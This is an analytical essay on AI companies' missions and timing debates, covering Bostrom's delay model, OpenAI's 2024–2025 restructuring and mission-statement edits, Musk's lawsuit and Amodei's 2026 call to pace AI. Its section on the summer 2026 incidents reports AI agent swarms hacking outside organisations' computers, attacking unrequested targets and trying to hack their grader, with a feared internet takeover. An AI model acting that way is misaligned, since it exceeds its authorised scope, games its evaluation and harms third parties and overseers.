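These limits depend heavily on whether AI can reverse ageing, and Amodei forecast only a doubled lifespan, which falls far short of that. The calculation also values each extra year of life equally, however many years a person already has. Bostrom admits that few people would risk their remaining years on a coin toss to double them. In later models he accounts for this and for people caring less about the distant future, and both changes make waiting more attractive.

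Bostrom also compares launch dates between now and never, and finds that a short delay, typically under ten years, is usually best. The best delay depends on how fast AI is becoming safer. A short wait is enough if safety research is moving very quickly, but if research is barely progressing, waiting reduces the risk very little while people go on dying. Long delays make sense when progress is slow but real and the initial risk is high.

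He then argues that waiting is more useful once AGI exists, because before then researchers can only study weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can test it, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research, so he expects AI to become safer very quickly for some months and more slowly after that. He recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years.

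This is a more precise version of the argument that Anthropic made in *Core views*. It has the same weakness as Altman's hope for short timelines and a slow take-off, because companies that race to AGI will probably still be racing when it is time to pause. The faster they all go, the less time the leader will have for a pause. Bostrom acknowledges that safety tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results, but his model assumes one decision-maker who can choose the best date.

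He is more convincing about the harm a badly run pause could do. It might come too early, so that people would refuse another when they needed it. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might leap ahead dangerously once it ended. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, and some, such as the risk of cheating, are reasons not to attempt one without strong international agreement. But extra time could still be valuable if countries could get it by safer means.

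Bostrom's paper gives little support to the claim that humanity needs AI to survive other dangers. In his basic model, an average person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year from ordinary causes. The dangers other than AI that Ord lists add about 0.09 percentage points, nearly thirty times less. Bostrom's case for speed therefore rests almost entirely on ageing and disease, and it would be much the same if pandemics and nuclear war posed no threat to humanity's existence.

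Bostrom reaches his conclusions by counting only the interests of people alive now. If future generations also count, avoiding extinction matters far more than speed, because they would get the cures even if the cures came late. On that view the 0.9-point comparison is the relevant one, and it favours waiting for as long as safety research is making progress. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even a very long delay can be right by that standard if it lowers existential risk. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote that he had planned to analyse the question this way too, but had left it for future work that "might never get done".

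The survival claim is stronger as an argument against giving up AI permanently. If the risk from other dangers stayed at 9% a century, humanity would have about a 61% chance of an existential catastrophe within a thousand years. Ord thinks humanity cannot live with risks like today's for more than a handful of centuries. That is a reason to build superintelligence eventually, if nothing else will lower the risk, but it supports a century of careful preparation as much as it supports a race.

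There are also ways to lower the risk without AGI. Ord describes machines that can read all the genetic material in a sample of waste water and so detect an unknown pathogen before anyone has symptoms. Better air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could stop infections spreading in offices and schools. These would work against engineered viruses as well as natural ones, and research on them doesn't help an attacker.

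### Who may make the trade

The comparison with surgery fails because a surgeon explains the risk to a patient, who can refuse. A company that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on more than eight billion people, nearly all of whom have had no chance to accept or refuse it.

Asking people what they want would matter even if every expert agreed on the risks, because people's interests differ. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, while the young and healthy can wait longer for a safer one. So no single launch date is best for everybody, and anyone who picks one favours some people over others. A company also can't work out what people want from their age. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, was 58 when he replied to Bostrom's paper and to a recent essay by Amodei. He called the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present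 circumstances, and feared that AI might kill him before he reached 65.

Defenders of the companies can answer that nobody consented to waiting either. Someone who dies of cancer in 2035 because governments slowed AI down will not have agreed to the delay, and no AI policy could get the consent of everyone it affects. Governments also impose risks without asking each person, for example when they license nuclear power stations. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands unanimous agreement. But voters can remove a government, courts can review its decisions, and it does not usually make money from the policy it is judging, as the three companies do from building AI. Neither the companies' missions nor their shareholders can give them authority over people who have no part in the companies.

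Sharing the benefits would not give it to them either. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) suggested that everyone exposed to the risk should receive a share of the gains as compensation. That would make the gamble fairer, and OpenAI's promise of broadly distributed benefits is similar. But people are owed compensation after someone has put them in danger, and it would be worth nothing if the gamble failed.

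## OpenAI's conversion, 2024 to 2025: rewriting the mission

OpenAI's answer to the question of who may decide on humanity's behalf was a nonprofit board, which controlled the company and had a duty to humanity rather than to shareholders. In a post on 27 December, OpenAI (2024) proposed ending that control. It dropped the proposal four months later, and in October 2025 it completed a restructuring that left the nonprofit with some of its powers, gave investors ordinary shares and removed the cap on their returns. Soon afterwards, OpenAI cut the mission statement in its tax return to a single sentence.

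### The December 2024 proposal

Under the plan, OpenAI's for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation and "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science.

OpenAI converted mainly because it needed money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. Large companies were now investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and OpenAI wrote that it again needed "more capital than we'd imagined", from investors who wanted conventional shares.

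OpenAI also complained that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". But its founders had chosen a nonprofit to keep investors' interests out of its decisions. Altman told an interviewer in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

As The News International pointed out at the time, the law requires a public benefit corporation's directors only to balance the mission against other interests, not to put it first. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He feared that a separate, well-funded nonprofit would give the business more room to become a "normal company". Meta, a competitor, also asked California's attorney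 general to block the conversion.

### The open letter

In April 2025 a group of legal scholars, nonprofit organisations and former employees, writing as Not for Private Gain, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's planned conversion. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates, including Geoffrey Hinton.

They began by distinguishing building AGI from making sure that it goes well. They pointed out that since April 2020 the purpose in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation had been to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that building AGI was only a means to that end. They quoted Brockman, who had said in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". If so, a stronger competitive position would advance the mission only if humanity were better off with OpenAI in front than with one of its rivals. The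 signatories argued that the main thing setting OpenAI apart was its legal duty to put humanity first, which the company was proposing to give up in order to compete better.

They also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They asked readers to imagine a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The shares would not be a new gift either, since the nonprofit would get them in exchange for an economic interest it already owned.

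The best reply is that control of a company is worth little if the company has fallen behind. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar argument to California's attorney general that May in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which answered a separate petition from Californian charities, foundations and labour leaders. The lawyers said that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's unusual structure, and that those who did invest had required it to change soon. They argued that if OpenAI could not raise more capital, a few companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI.

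In this reply, OpenAI explained why it wanted to replace capped profits with ordinary shares, but not why the nonprofit had to give up control. The signatories had already written that OpenAI had not explained how nonprofit control was related to the profit caps.

### Altman's letter of May 2025

On 5 May, ten days before the lawyers wrote their reply, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing the plan since October 2024 and later credited the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by herself and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. The open letter may have helped, but the attorneys general, unlike its signatories, could take OpenAI to court.

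OpenAI published a letter from Altman to his employees alongside the announcement. He wrote that people were using ChatGPT for scientific work, programming, health problems and advice about difficult situations, and called this service one of the "most direct fulfillments of our mission we can imagine".

The Charter's mission concerns AGI, and ChatGPT was not AGI by the Charter's definition, so Altman was claiming that OpenAI had begun to achieve its mission before building AGI. The company had already moved towards this idea in its December post, where it wrote that it now saw the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system".

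The new claim is easier to check than a promise about the distant future. OpenAI's lawyers put the number of ChatGPT users at more than 500 million, most of whom used it for free. These figures show that people want the product, but not how much good it does or whom it harms. If free chatbots fulfil the mission, OpenAI's competitors are fulfilling it too. In December OpenAI had welcomed this, writing that its example could "inspire other organizations to advance the mission". In May its lawyers' letter described the growth of other AI companies as a threat to the mission.

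Altman said that making OpenAI's services available to all of humanity required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. He said OpenAI could not supply as much AI as people wanted, and he expected them to want more as it improved.

This extends the resource argument of 2019. OpenAI said then that it needed billions to reach safe AGI, a goal it could in principle achieve, and that it would work out how to make a return afterwards. In 2025 the money was for supplying a service to everyone, and because demand for the service grows with its quality, OpenAI would never have enough. The argument also makes it much harder to object to any particular product. In 2019 a sceptic could ask whether selling something brought safe AGI closer or distracted from it, but if use of the product is itself the mission, nearly every sale advances it.

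Altman acknowledged little danger from AI. He wrote that people would not use it only for good, but that OpenAI trusted humanity and thought the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". He gave no reason for this estimate, which covers only misuse and not AI that acts against people's wishes.

Altman also described a change of heart about who should have AI, writing that many people around OpenAI in its early days had thought only a few trusted people should have it. He had held that view himself, and in June 2015 had proposed five governors for the technology, but the public had read the opposite in OpenAI's launch post that December.

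### Why the cap had to go

Altman wrote that the cap on investors' profits had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world of "many great AGI companies".

He did not spell out the reasoning, but it was probably that a company that built AGI alone might collect an enormous share of the world's wealth, and the cap would stop that wealth from going to a few investors. In 2019 Altman had said that OpenAI might capture "all future value in the universe", which would be "not okay for one group of investors to have". By the same reasoning, if many companies build AGI, competition should push down prices and profits, and nobody will get rich enough to need a cap.

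The argument does not explain why OpenAI needed to remove the cap. If competition will keep profits below the cap, the cap costs investors nothing, and they have reason to object to it only if there is some chance of reaching it. The removal therefore matters most if one company pulls far ahead, the case for which OpenAI had designed the cap and which Altman said had become unlikely.

Altman's lawyers gave a better reason, which was that investors and employees found the capped interests hard to understand and value, while every major competitor could offer ordinary shares. Altman also called the old structure complex and the new one simpler. This is a real commercial disadvantage, but it differs from his main argument because it would apply just as well in a world with one dominant company. Altman did not mention that he had defended the cap as a safety measure in 2023.

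### The October 2025 settlement

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

*Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not for Private Gain, the group behind the open letter, compares the outcome with the previous arrangement. The table summarizes its findings.

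| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security decisions only |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole company | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | The appointment of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI, if OpenAI builds it? | The nonprofit | The company | The company |
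| What does the nonprofit own? | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | A reported $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |
| Does the Charter's promise to help a careful rival apply? | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but the certificate of incorporation does not include it |

The group concluded that the outcome was much better than the original proposal but still "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission. In its view, OpenAI had raised its commercial goals "from means to end".

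Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. If OpenAI's value never exceeds the combined caps on what investors and employees could receive, the old arrangement would have left the nonprofit with almost nothing, and 26% is far better. If the value reaches ten times the combined caps, the nonprofit would have received 90% under the old arrangement. The two arrangements are equal when the value is about 1.35 times the combined caps, ignoring the nonprofit's small earlier stake and its right to more shares. OpenAI has not published the combined caps, so outsiders can't say how OpenAI's value compared with them. But in 2019 OpenAI predicted "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff, and by that forecast the nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar argument before the deal, and thought a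 fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced that it would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

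The extra shares depend on OpenAI's share price rising more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of nearly 17% a year. Not for Private Gain raised the concern that this would tempt the nonprofit to favour speed. The nonprofit can stop a release through its safety committee, but it would be richer if the company grew fast.

**The conditions.** Neither attorney general opposed the deal, in exchange for a list of commitments. Jennings set out Delaware's in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and the California Attorney General put similar ones into the signed agreement with OpenAI. The most important are these:

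- The company must have the same mission as the nonprofit, and must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out that mission.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
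- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. A second director must also leave the company's board within a year.
- OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to change the company's mission or to give up its right to appoint directors.

These promises are stronger than most of OpenAI's earlier ones because two public officials can hold the company to them. Jennings's office explained that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". This arrangement is odd because she is elected by the voters of a state with about a million people. But those voters can remove her, which is more accountability than any other frontier AI company offers the public.

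The arrangement's weakness is that the two boards overlap. When the deal closed, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. These directors must put humanity first when they act for the nonprofit, but balance its interests against shareholders' when they act for the company. California's agreement requires them to take annual training on the difference between these duties.

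Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year by a two-thirds vote. If votes are proportional to shares, the Foundation's 26% is too small to block a removal, but the other shareholders would need Microsoft and nearly everyone else to agree.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He had been harsher in May, when Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) quoted him as saying that OpenAI had rushed risky technology to market faster than its for-profit competitors.

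In November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed him, and he returned to the job before the end of the month. The board lost even though it had complete legal control at the time, far more than it has now. Critics attributed the employees' support partly to their financial stakes in the company, a claim OpenAI's lawyers called "outrageous" and unsupported. Whatever the employees' motives, the episode suggests that the nonprofit's formal powers will matter only if its directors can withstand pressure from the people whose work and money the company needs.

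OpenAI's later fundraising also bears on the argument of December 2024. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made $22.5 billion of its investment conditional on OpenAI completing the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). It invested even though the nonprofit could still appoint every director. As the open letter had suggested, OpenAI evidently did not need to end nonprofit control altogether to raise the money, though it may have needed to weaken that control.

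### The mission in the tax returns

*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026), by a programmer and blogger, collects the mission descriptions in OpenAI's tax returns from 2016 to 2024. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), an article in Fortune, prints the wording. There are six versions, so OpenAI changed the text five times, not six.

| Tax years | Mission as OpenAI gave it | What the edit did |
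|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | To "advance digital intelligence" in the way with the best chance of helping humanity "as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; to help the world build safe AI and spread its benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible; to work "as part of a larger community" and "openly share our plans and capabilities" | First version |
| 2018 and 2019 | The same, without the last promise | Removed the larger community and open sharing |
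| 2020 | The same, but to benefit "humanity" | Removed "as a whole" |
| 2021 | To "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity", still unconstrained by financial return; to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" and spread its benefits widely and evenly | Removed helping the world to build safe AI; OpenAI would build it |
| 2022 and 2023 | To build AI that "safely benefits humanity"; the rest almost unchanged | Added "safely" |
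| 2024 | To ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" | Removed "safely", safe and responsible deployment, freedom from financial return, and wide and even distribution |

OpenAI made most of the edits after it had changed what it did. It dropped open sharing from its tax return for 2018, the year in which the Charter warned that OpenAI would publish less. In its tax returns for 2019 to 2023, it still described itself as unconstrained by a need for financial return, while it was raising billions from investors. OpenAI wrote in its December 2024 post that by 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue in order to raise more capital. Deleting the phrase made the tax return more accurate, although the phrase was defensible on a narrow reading because the nonprofit had no legal obligation to make a profit.

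Until 2021, OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build safe AI. That year it changed its stated mission to building general-purpose AI itself, and it kept that wording for three years. This contradicted the Charter's promise to count the mission as fulfilled if others succeeded. The 2024 sentence replaced "build" with "ensure", which brought the mission closer to the Charter in this respect.

### Ebrahim and the word "safely"

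OpenAI's deletion of "safely" drew criticism. In early 2026 Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University scholar of nonprofit accountability, argued that the changes to the mission were an explicit sign that OpenAI now ranked profit above product safety (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He pointed out that OpenAI had dropped "safely" at the same time as the language about being free from the need for financial return, and that investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would have turned the money into debt if OpenAI did not convert. He also thought it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentioned it.

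The deletion is weak evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed. The new sentence is the opening line of the Charter, which OpenAI published in April 2018, when it had no investors. The purpose in the certificate of incorporation has begun with the same words since 2020. The Charter's opening line has never contained "safely", though in the next sentence OpenAI says that it will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". "Safely" was in the tax returns for only two years, 2022 and 2023. All the earlier versions mentioned safe AI without using that word, as Gioino's own list shows, although she wrote that every filing before the deletion contained it.

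OpenAI filed the 2024 return in November 2025, within weeks of promising California's attorney general that the company and the nonprofit would share the mission in the certificate. One innocent explanation is that its lawyers copied that mission onto the tax form. This is a guess, but it would explain why every other phrase disappeared too, including the ones that had nothing to do with safety.

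Ebrahim's point about accountability is stronger. The directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety, and the mission now mentions only benefit. It clearly rules out an AGI that kills everyone. It is much less clear whether it rules out a product that helps hundreds of millions of people and seriously harms a few thousand, since someone could argue that humanity as a whole still benefits. "Safely benefits humanity" would have been a better standard for such a case. The lawsuits Ebrahim mentions involve this kind of harm, with people accusing OpenAI's products of psychological manipulation and of contributing to deaths. The Charter's phrase "safe and beneficial" doesn't fill the gap, because it describes AGI and not a chatbot.

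Ebrahim went too far in writing that the nonprofit, by keeping only 26% of the shares, had given up nearly three-quarters of its control. Control depends on the Foundation's special right to appoint directors, which Ebrahim himself listed along with the other safety conditions. The Foundation would have that right even with a much smaller stake. The nonprofit did lose a great deal of control, but the size of its stake doesn't show how much.

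He and most other commentators also passed over the word "evenly", which OpenAI deleted at the same time. The Charter and the agreements with the attorneys general still include the word "safe", but neither promises to spread AI's benefits evenly. The Charter commits OpenAI to using its influence over AGI "for the benefit of all", which would allow some people to benefit far more than others.

Willison notes that the tax authority can use the description on a tax return to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption. But the attorneys general enforce the purpose stated in the certificate, and their agreements with OpenAI refer to the certificate and the Charter, not to the tax return. Editing the return therefore changes what OpenAI tells the government and the public, but probably not its legal duties.

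Gioino reported OpenAI's answer that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". The quotation comes from the December 2024 post, published more than a year before Ebrahim's article, in a passage where OpenAI was explaining how it had rephrased its mission around 2019, not why it removed "safely" in 2025. Delaware's attorney general came closer to addressing the removal, though she didn't mention the tax return. Her office described OpenAI's mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. The missing word matters less if she would argue the same in court.

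### The founding statements in court

Musk's lawsuit was the most direct attempt to make OpenAI's founding statements legally binding. His main claim relied on charitable trust law, which requires anyone who accepts money for a stated charitable purpose to use it for that purpose. On this theory, the early emails and launch documents set the terms on which he had given the money.

The first exhibit in Musk's complaint was Altman's 2015 email proposing an AI project that would belong "to the world". OpenAI's certificate of incorporation from that December also helped his case, because it states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person" and that its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose (Latsonas, *The Punctilio of Humanity*, 2026).

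On 11 April 2025, former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief supporting Musk, in which they called nonprofit control "a crucial part" of OpenAI's strategy and a safeguard against straying from the mission. A month later, OpenAI's lawyers quoted the brief to California's attorney general as proof that the 2019 structure had served the mission well.

OpenAI disputed that Musk's donations, which he had made indirectly, had created an enforceable trust. It also argued that the nonprofit had not given its assets away, because in 2019 it had transferred some of them to the for-profit arm in exchange for a stake that an independent valuation found to be worth as much. In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI said its "one mission" since December 2015 had been to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. That wording comes from the 2018 Charter. The launch post stated a different goal, free of any need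 for financial return, and Musk's complaint was about that difference.

Musk had also asked California for permission to sue on the state's behalf, but the attorney general refused. Musk therefore had to sue as a donor with a grievance of his own, and so it mattered when he had first learned of the change.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts his claim at $150 billion. According to Latsonas, Musk's side brought up the danger of human extinction so often that the judge asked them to stop. The jurors found that he had sued too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that the verdict form asked about the deadline first, so the jurors never reached the questions of whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and whether Microsoft had helped it do so. The jury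 was only advisory, and its finding took effect when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 20 May.

Musk could not appeal immediately, because part of the case was still open and a party normally has to wait for the whole case to end. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost so that he could appeal them. When Mondaq's commentary appeared, some time after 10 August, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. The remaining claims concern competition law, including whether OpenAI and Microsoft unfairly shut out rivals such as Musk's AI company. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the entire dispute.

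## 2026: benefits become an argument for limits

In January 2026 Dario Amodei argued that nobody could stop advanced AI or slow it down very much, but in September he asked the whole industry to slow down. At the end of November OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders kept promising cures, growth and scientific discovery throughout the year, but by the autumn they thought people could wait a little longer for these benefits.

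### Amodei's January essay

On 26 January, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay of about 20,000 words on what could go wrong with AI. His 2024 essay had described a world in which everything goes right. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as writing that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". According to Semafor, he thought that AI better than people at "essentially everything" could be two years away.

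He described five kinds of danger. AI systems might develop goals of their own and turn against people. Individuals might use AI to make biological weapons. Dictators might use it to watch and control their citizens so thoroughly that nobody could overthrow them. AI might destroy jobs faster than people could adapt, and leave very few people with most of the wealth. Very fast progress might also cause harm that nobody had foreseen.

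Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought Amodei's remedies were more worth reading than his warnings. Amodei wanted more AI safety research, laws requiring companies to be open about their models' risks, legal limits on AI surveillance, and controls on exporting advanced chips to China.

He rejected a halt. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company stopped, others would get there almost as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian governments would carry on. This is the inevitability argument with rival governments added. He thought there was room only to go slightly slower. If export controls kept China behind, he argued, the democracies could use some of their lead to build more carefully.

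The argument from simplicity doesn't fit well with the argument for export controls. The controls can work only if powerful AI needs scarce equipment that a few countries control, and those countries could use that control to limit their own companies too. Amodei's better argument was that no government could make a determined rival stop.

Quartz read the essay as a "positioning statement" in which Amodei asked society to restrain a technology that his own company was racing to build, and presented Anthropic as the only company openly worried about it. That may be true, but the laws he asked for would also bind Anthropic.

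### Anthropic weakens its promise to pause

Four weeks later Anthropic applied the same reasoning to itself. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it had promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on public disclosure, and in it Anthropic promised to publish its plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models.

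Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That could well happen, but Anthropic promised to pause only when it had a comfortable lead, which is when pausing is easiest. The promise does not apply in a close race, when the temptation to neglect safety is strongest. In November Amodei wrote that American AI companies were rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have the lead its policy requires.

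The change did make the policy more candid. If Anthropic had already concluded that it would not pause alone, leaving the old promise in place would have misled people who relied on it.

### OpenAI's principles and its Charter

On 26 April OpenAI published Altman's *Our principles* (2026). The five principles are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They cover much of the same ground as the 2018 Charter but leave out important parts of it.

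| Subject | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, by building it or helping others to | The same aim, without the second route |
| AGI | OpenAI defines the term and uses it in every clause | Altman uses the term twice and doesn't define it |
| Power | OpenAI will not help anyone to concentrate power unduly | OpenAI will resist concentrated power, and AI companies should not make the key decisions alone |
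| Whose interests come first | OpenAI's main fiduciary duty is to humanity, and it will minimise conflicts of interest | No such duty, and nothing on conflicts of interest |
| A careful rival close to AGI | OpenAI will stop competing and help | OpenAI expects "periods" of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further |
| Why OpenAI needs to be large | It must be at the cutting edge to influence AGI's effects on society | Everyone needs cheap and plentiful AI, which takes "huge amounts of AI infrastructure" |

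OpenAI still publishes the Charter, as it promised California's attorney general in 2025, so the April post did not repeal it. But OpenAI now has a second set of principles, which omits the Charter's two most demanding promises, the duty to humanity and the promise to step aside. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not mention the Charter or explain why the two promises were missing.

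The new emphasis is on access. Altman wrote that OpenAI's goal was to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", and that giving everyone AI with a lot of computing power would lead to new science and a much better quality of life. He called the result "universal prosperity", and used this prospect to explain why OpenAI did things that he admitted looked "weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was relatively small. He had made much the same argument in his letter of May 2025 and in *Abundant Intelligence*.

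Altman contrasted a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". Wide access alone does not decentralize power. ChatGPT lets people do more than before, but OpenAI still owns the model, sets its rules and can withdraw it. In 2015 OpenAI had planned to address this problem by distributing the technology itself.

Altman also wrote that OpenAI might one day have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", by which he meant society's ability to withstand AI's effects. He conceded that keeping people safe might require giving them less of the benefit. He did not expect such a trade-off soon, and he called OpenAI's old worry about releasing GPT-2 "misplaced".

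### The summer's incidents and the call to slow down

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity work. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) lists the cases. In the most serious one, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

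In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This was a worry rather than a calculation, but it concerned behaviour people had already seen.

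His other reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He thought it had drastically sped up progress since the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He wrote that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

Amodei called his remedy pacing, which he distinguished from halting. Companies would go on training models but would take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. He proposed three measures:

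1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors may be illegal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

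Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) adds that Amodei wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards while they waited for laws. He still wanted to withhold advanced chips from China, so that democracies would keep their lead during a slowdown. Most of his September plan depends on political institutions, which he had compared in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

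### How much delay costs

Amodei still made the opportunity-cost argument. He opened the September essay with the benefits, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. He had made much the same forecast in 2024, but had counted the five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI. Counting from 2026 brings the cures closer, which makes the case for hurrying sound stronger. In the essay he also mentioned his father's death again, and added that he had survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

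He asked for more time anyway, and we can roughly estimate how much safer a delay would have to make AI. At the rate of 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom used, about 124 million people die in two years, or 1.5% of everyone alive. Suppose that AI could have saved them all, and that each of these deaths counts as much as a death in an extinction. Leaving other existential dangers aside, a two-year delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1.5 percentage points. In 2023 Amodei estimated a 10% to 25% chance of AI going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. That range covers misuse and conflict as well as AI turning on people, so it is not an estimate of extinction. If extinction made up half of the lower figure, the delay would have to reduce its chance from 5% to below 3.5%. The delay would not be worth it if researchers learned little in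 the extra time, and nobody can know in advance how much they would learn.

Amodei argued that researchers would learn a great deal with more time to study current models, which he called an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He had not supported the pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter asked for in 2023. He thought it "made little sense" because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone, and he compared studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom had similarly concluded that time is most valuable once researchers have very capable systems to test.

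This explains why safety researchers can use the time better now, but it does not answer every argument for a pause in 2023. Amodei also wrote that time is needed because society must have a say in how people use AI, and public deliberation takes a while. That was just as true in 2023, when governments had even less idea of what was coming.

### The replies

Altman replied on X the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Financial Express, *'We must slow the pace'*, 2026). He promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) cautioned that he had not endorsed the whole plan.

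His speed is some of the best evidence yet for Anthropic's "race to the top". Amodei's own evidence is anecdotal. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

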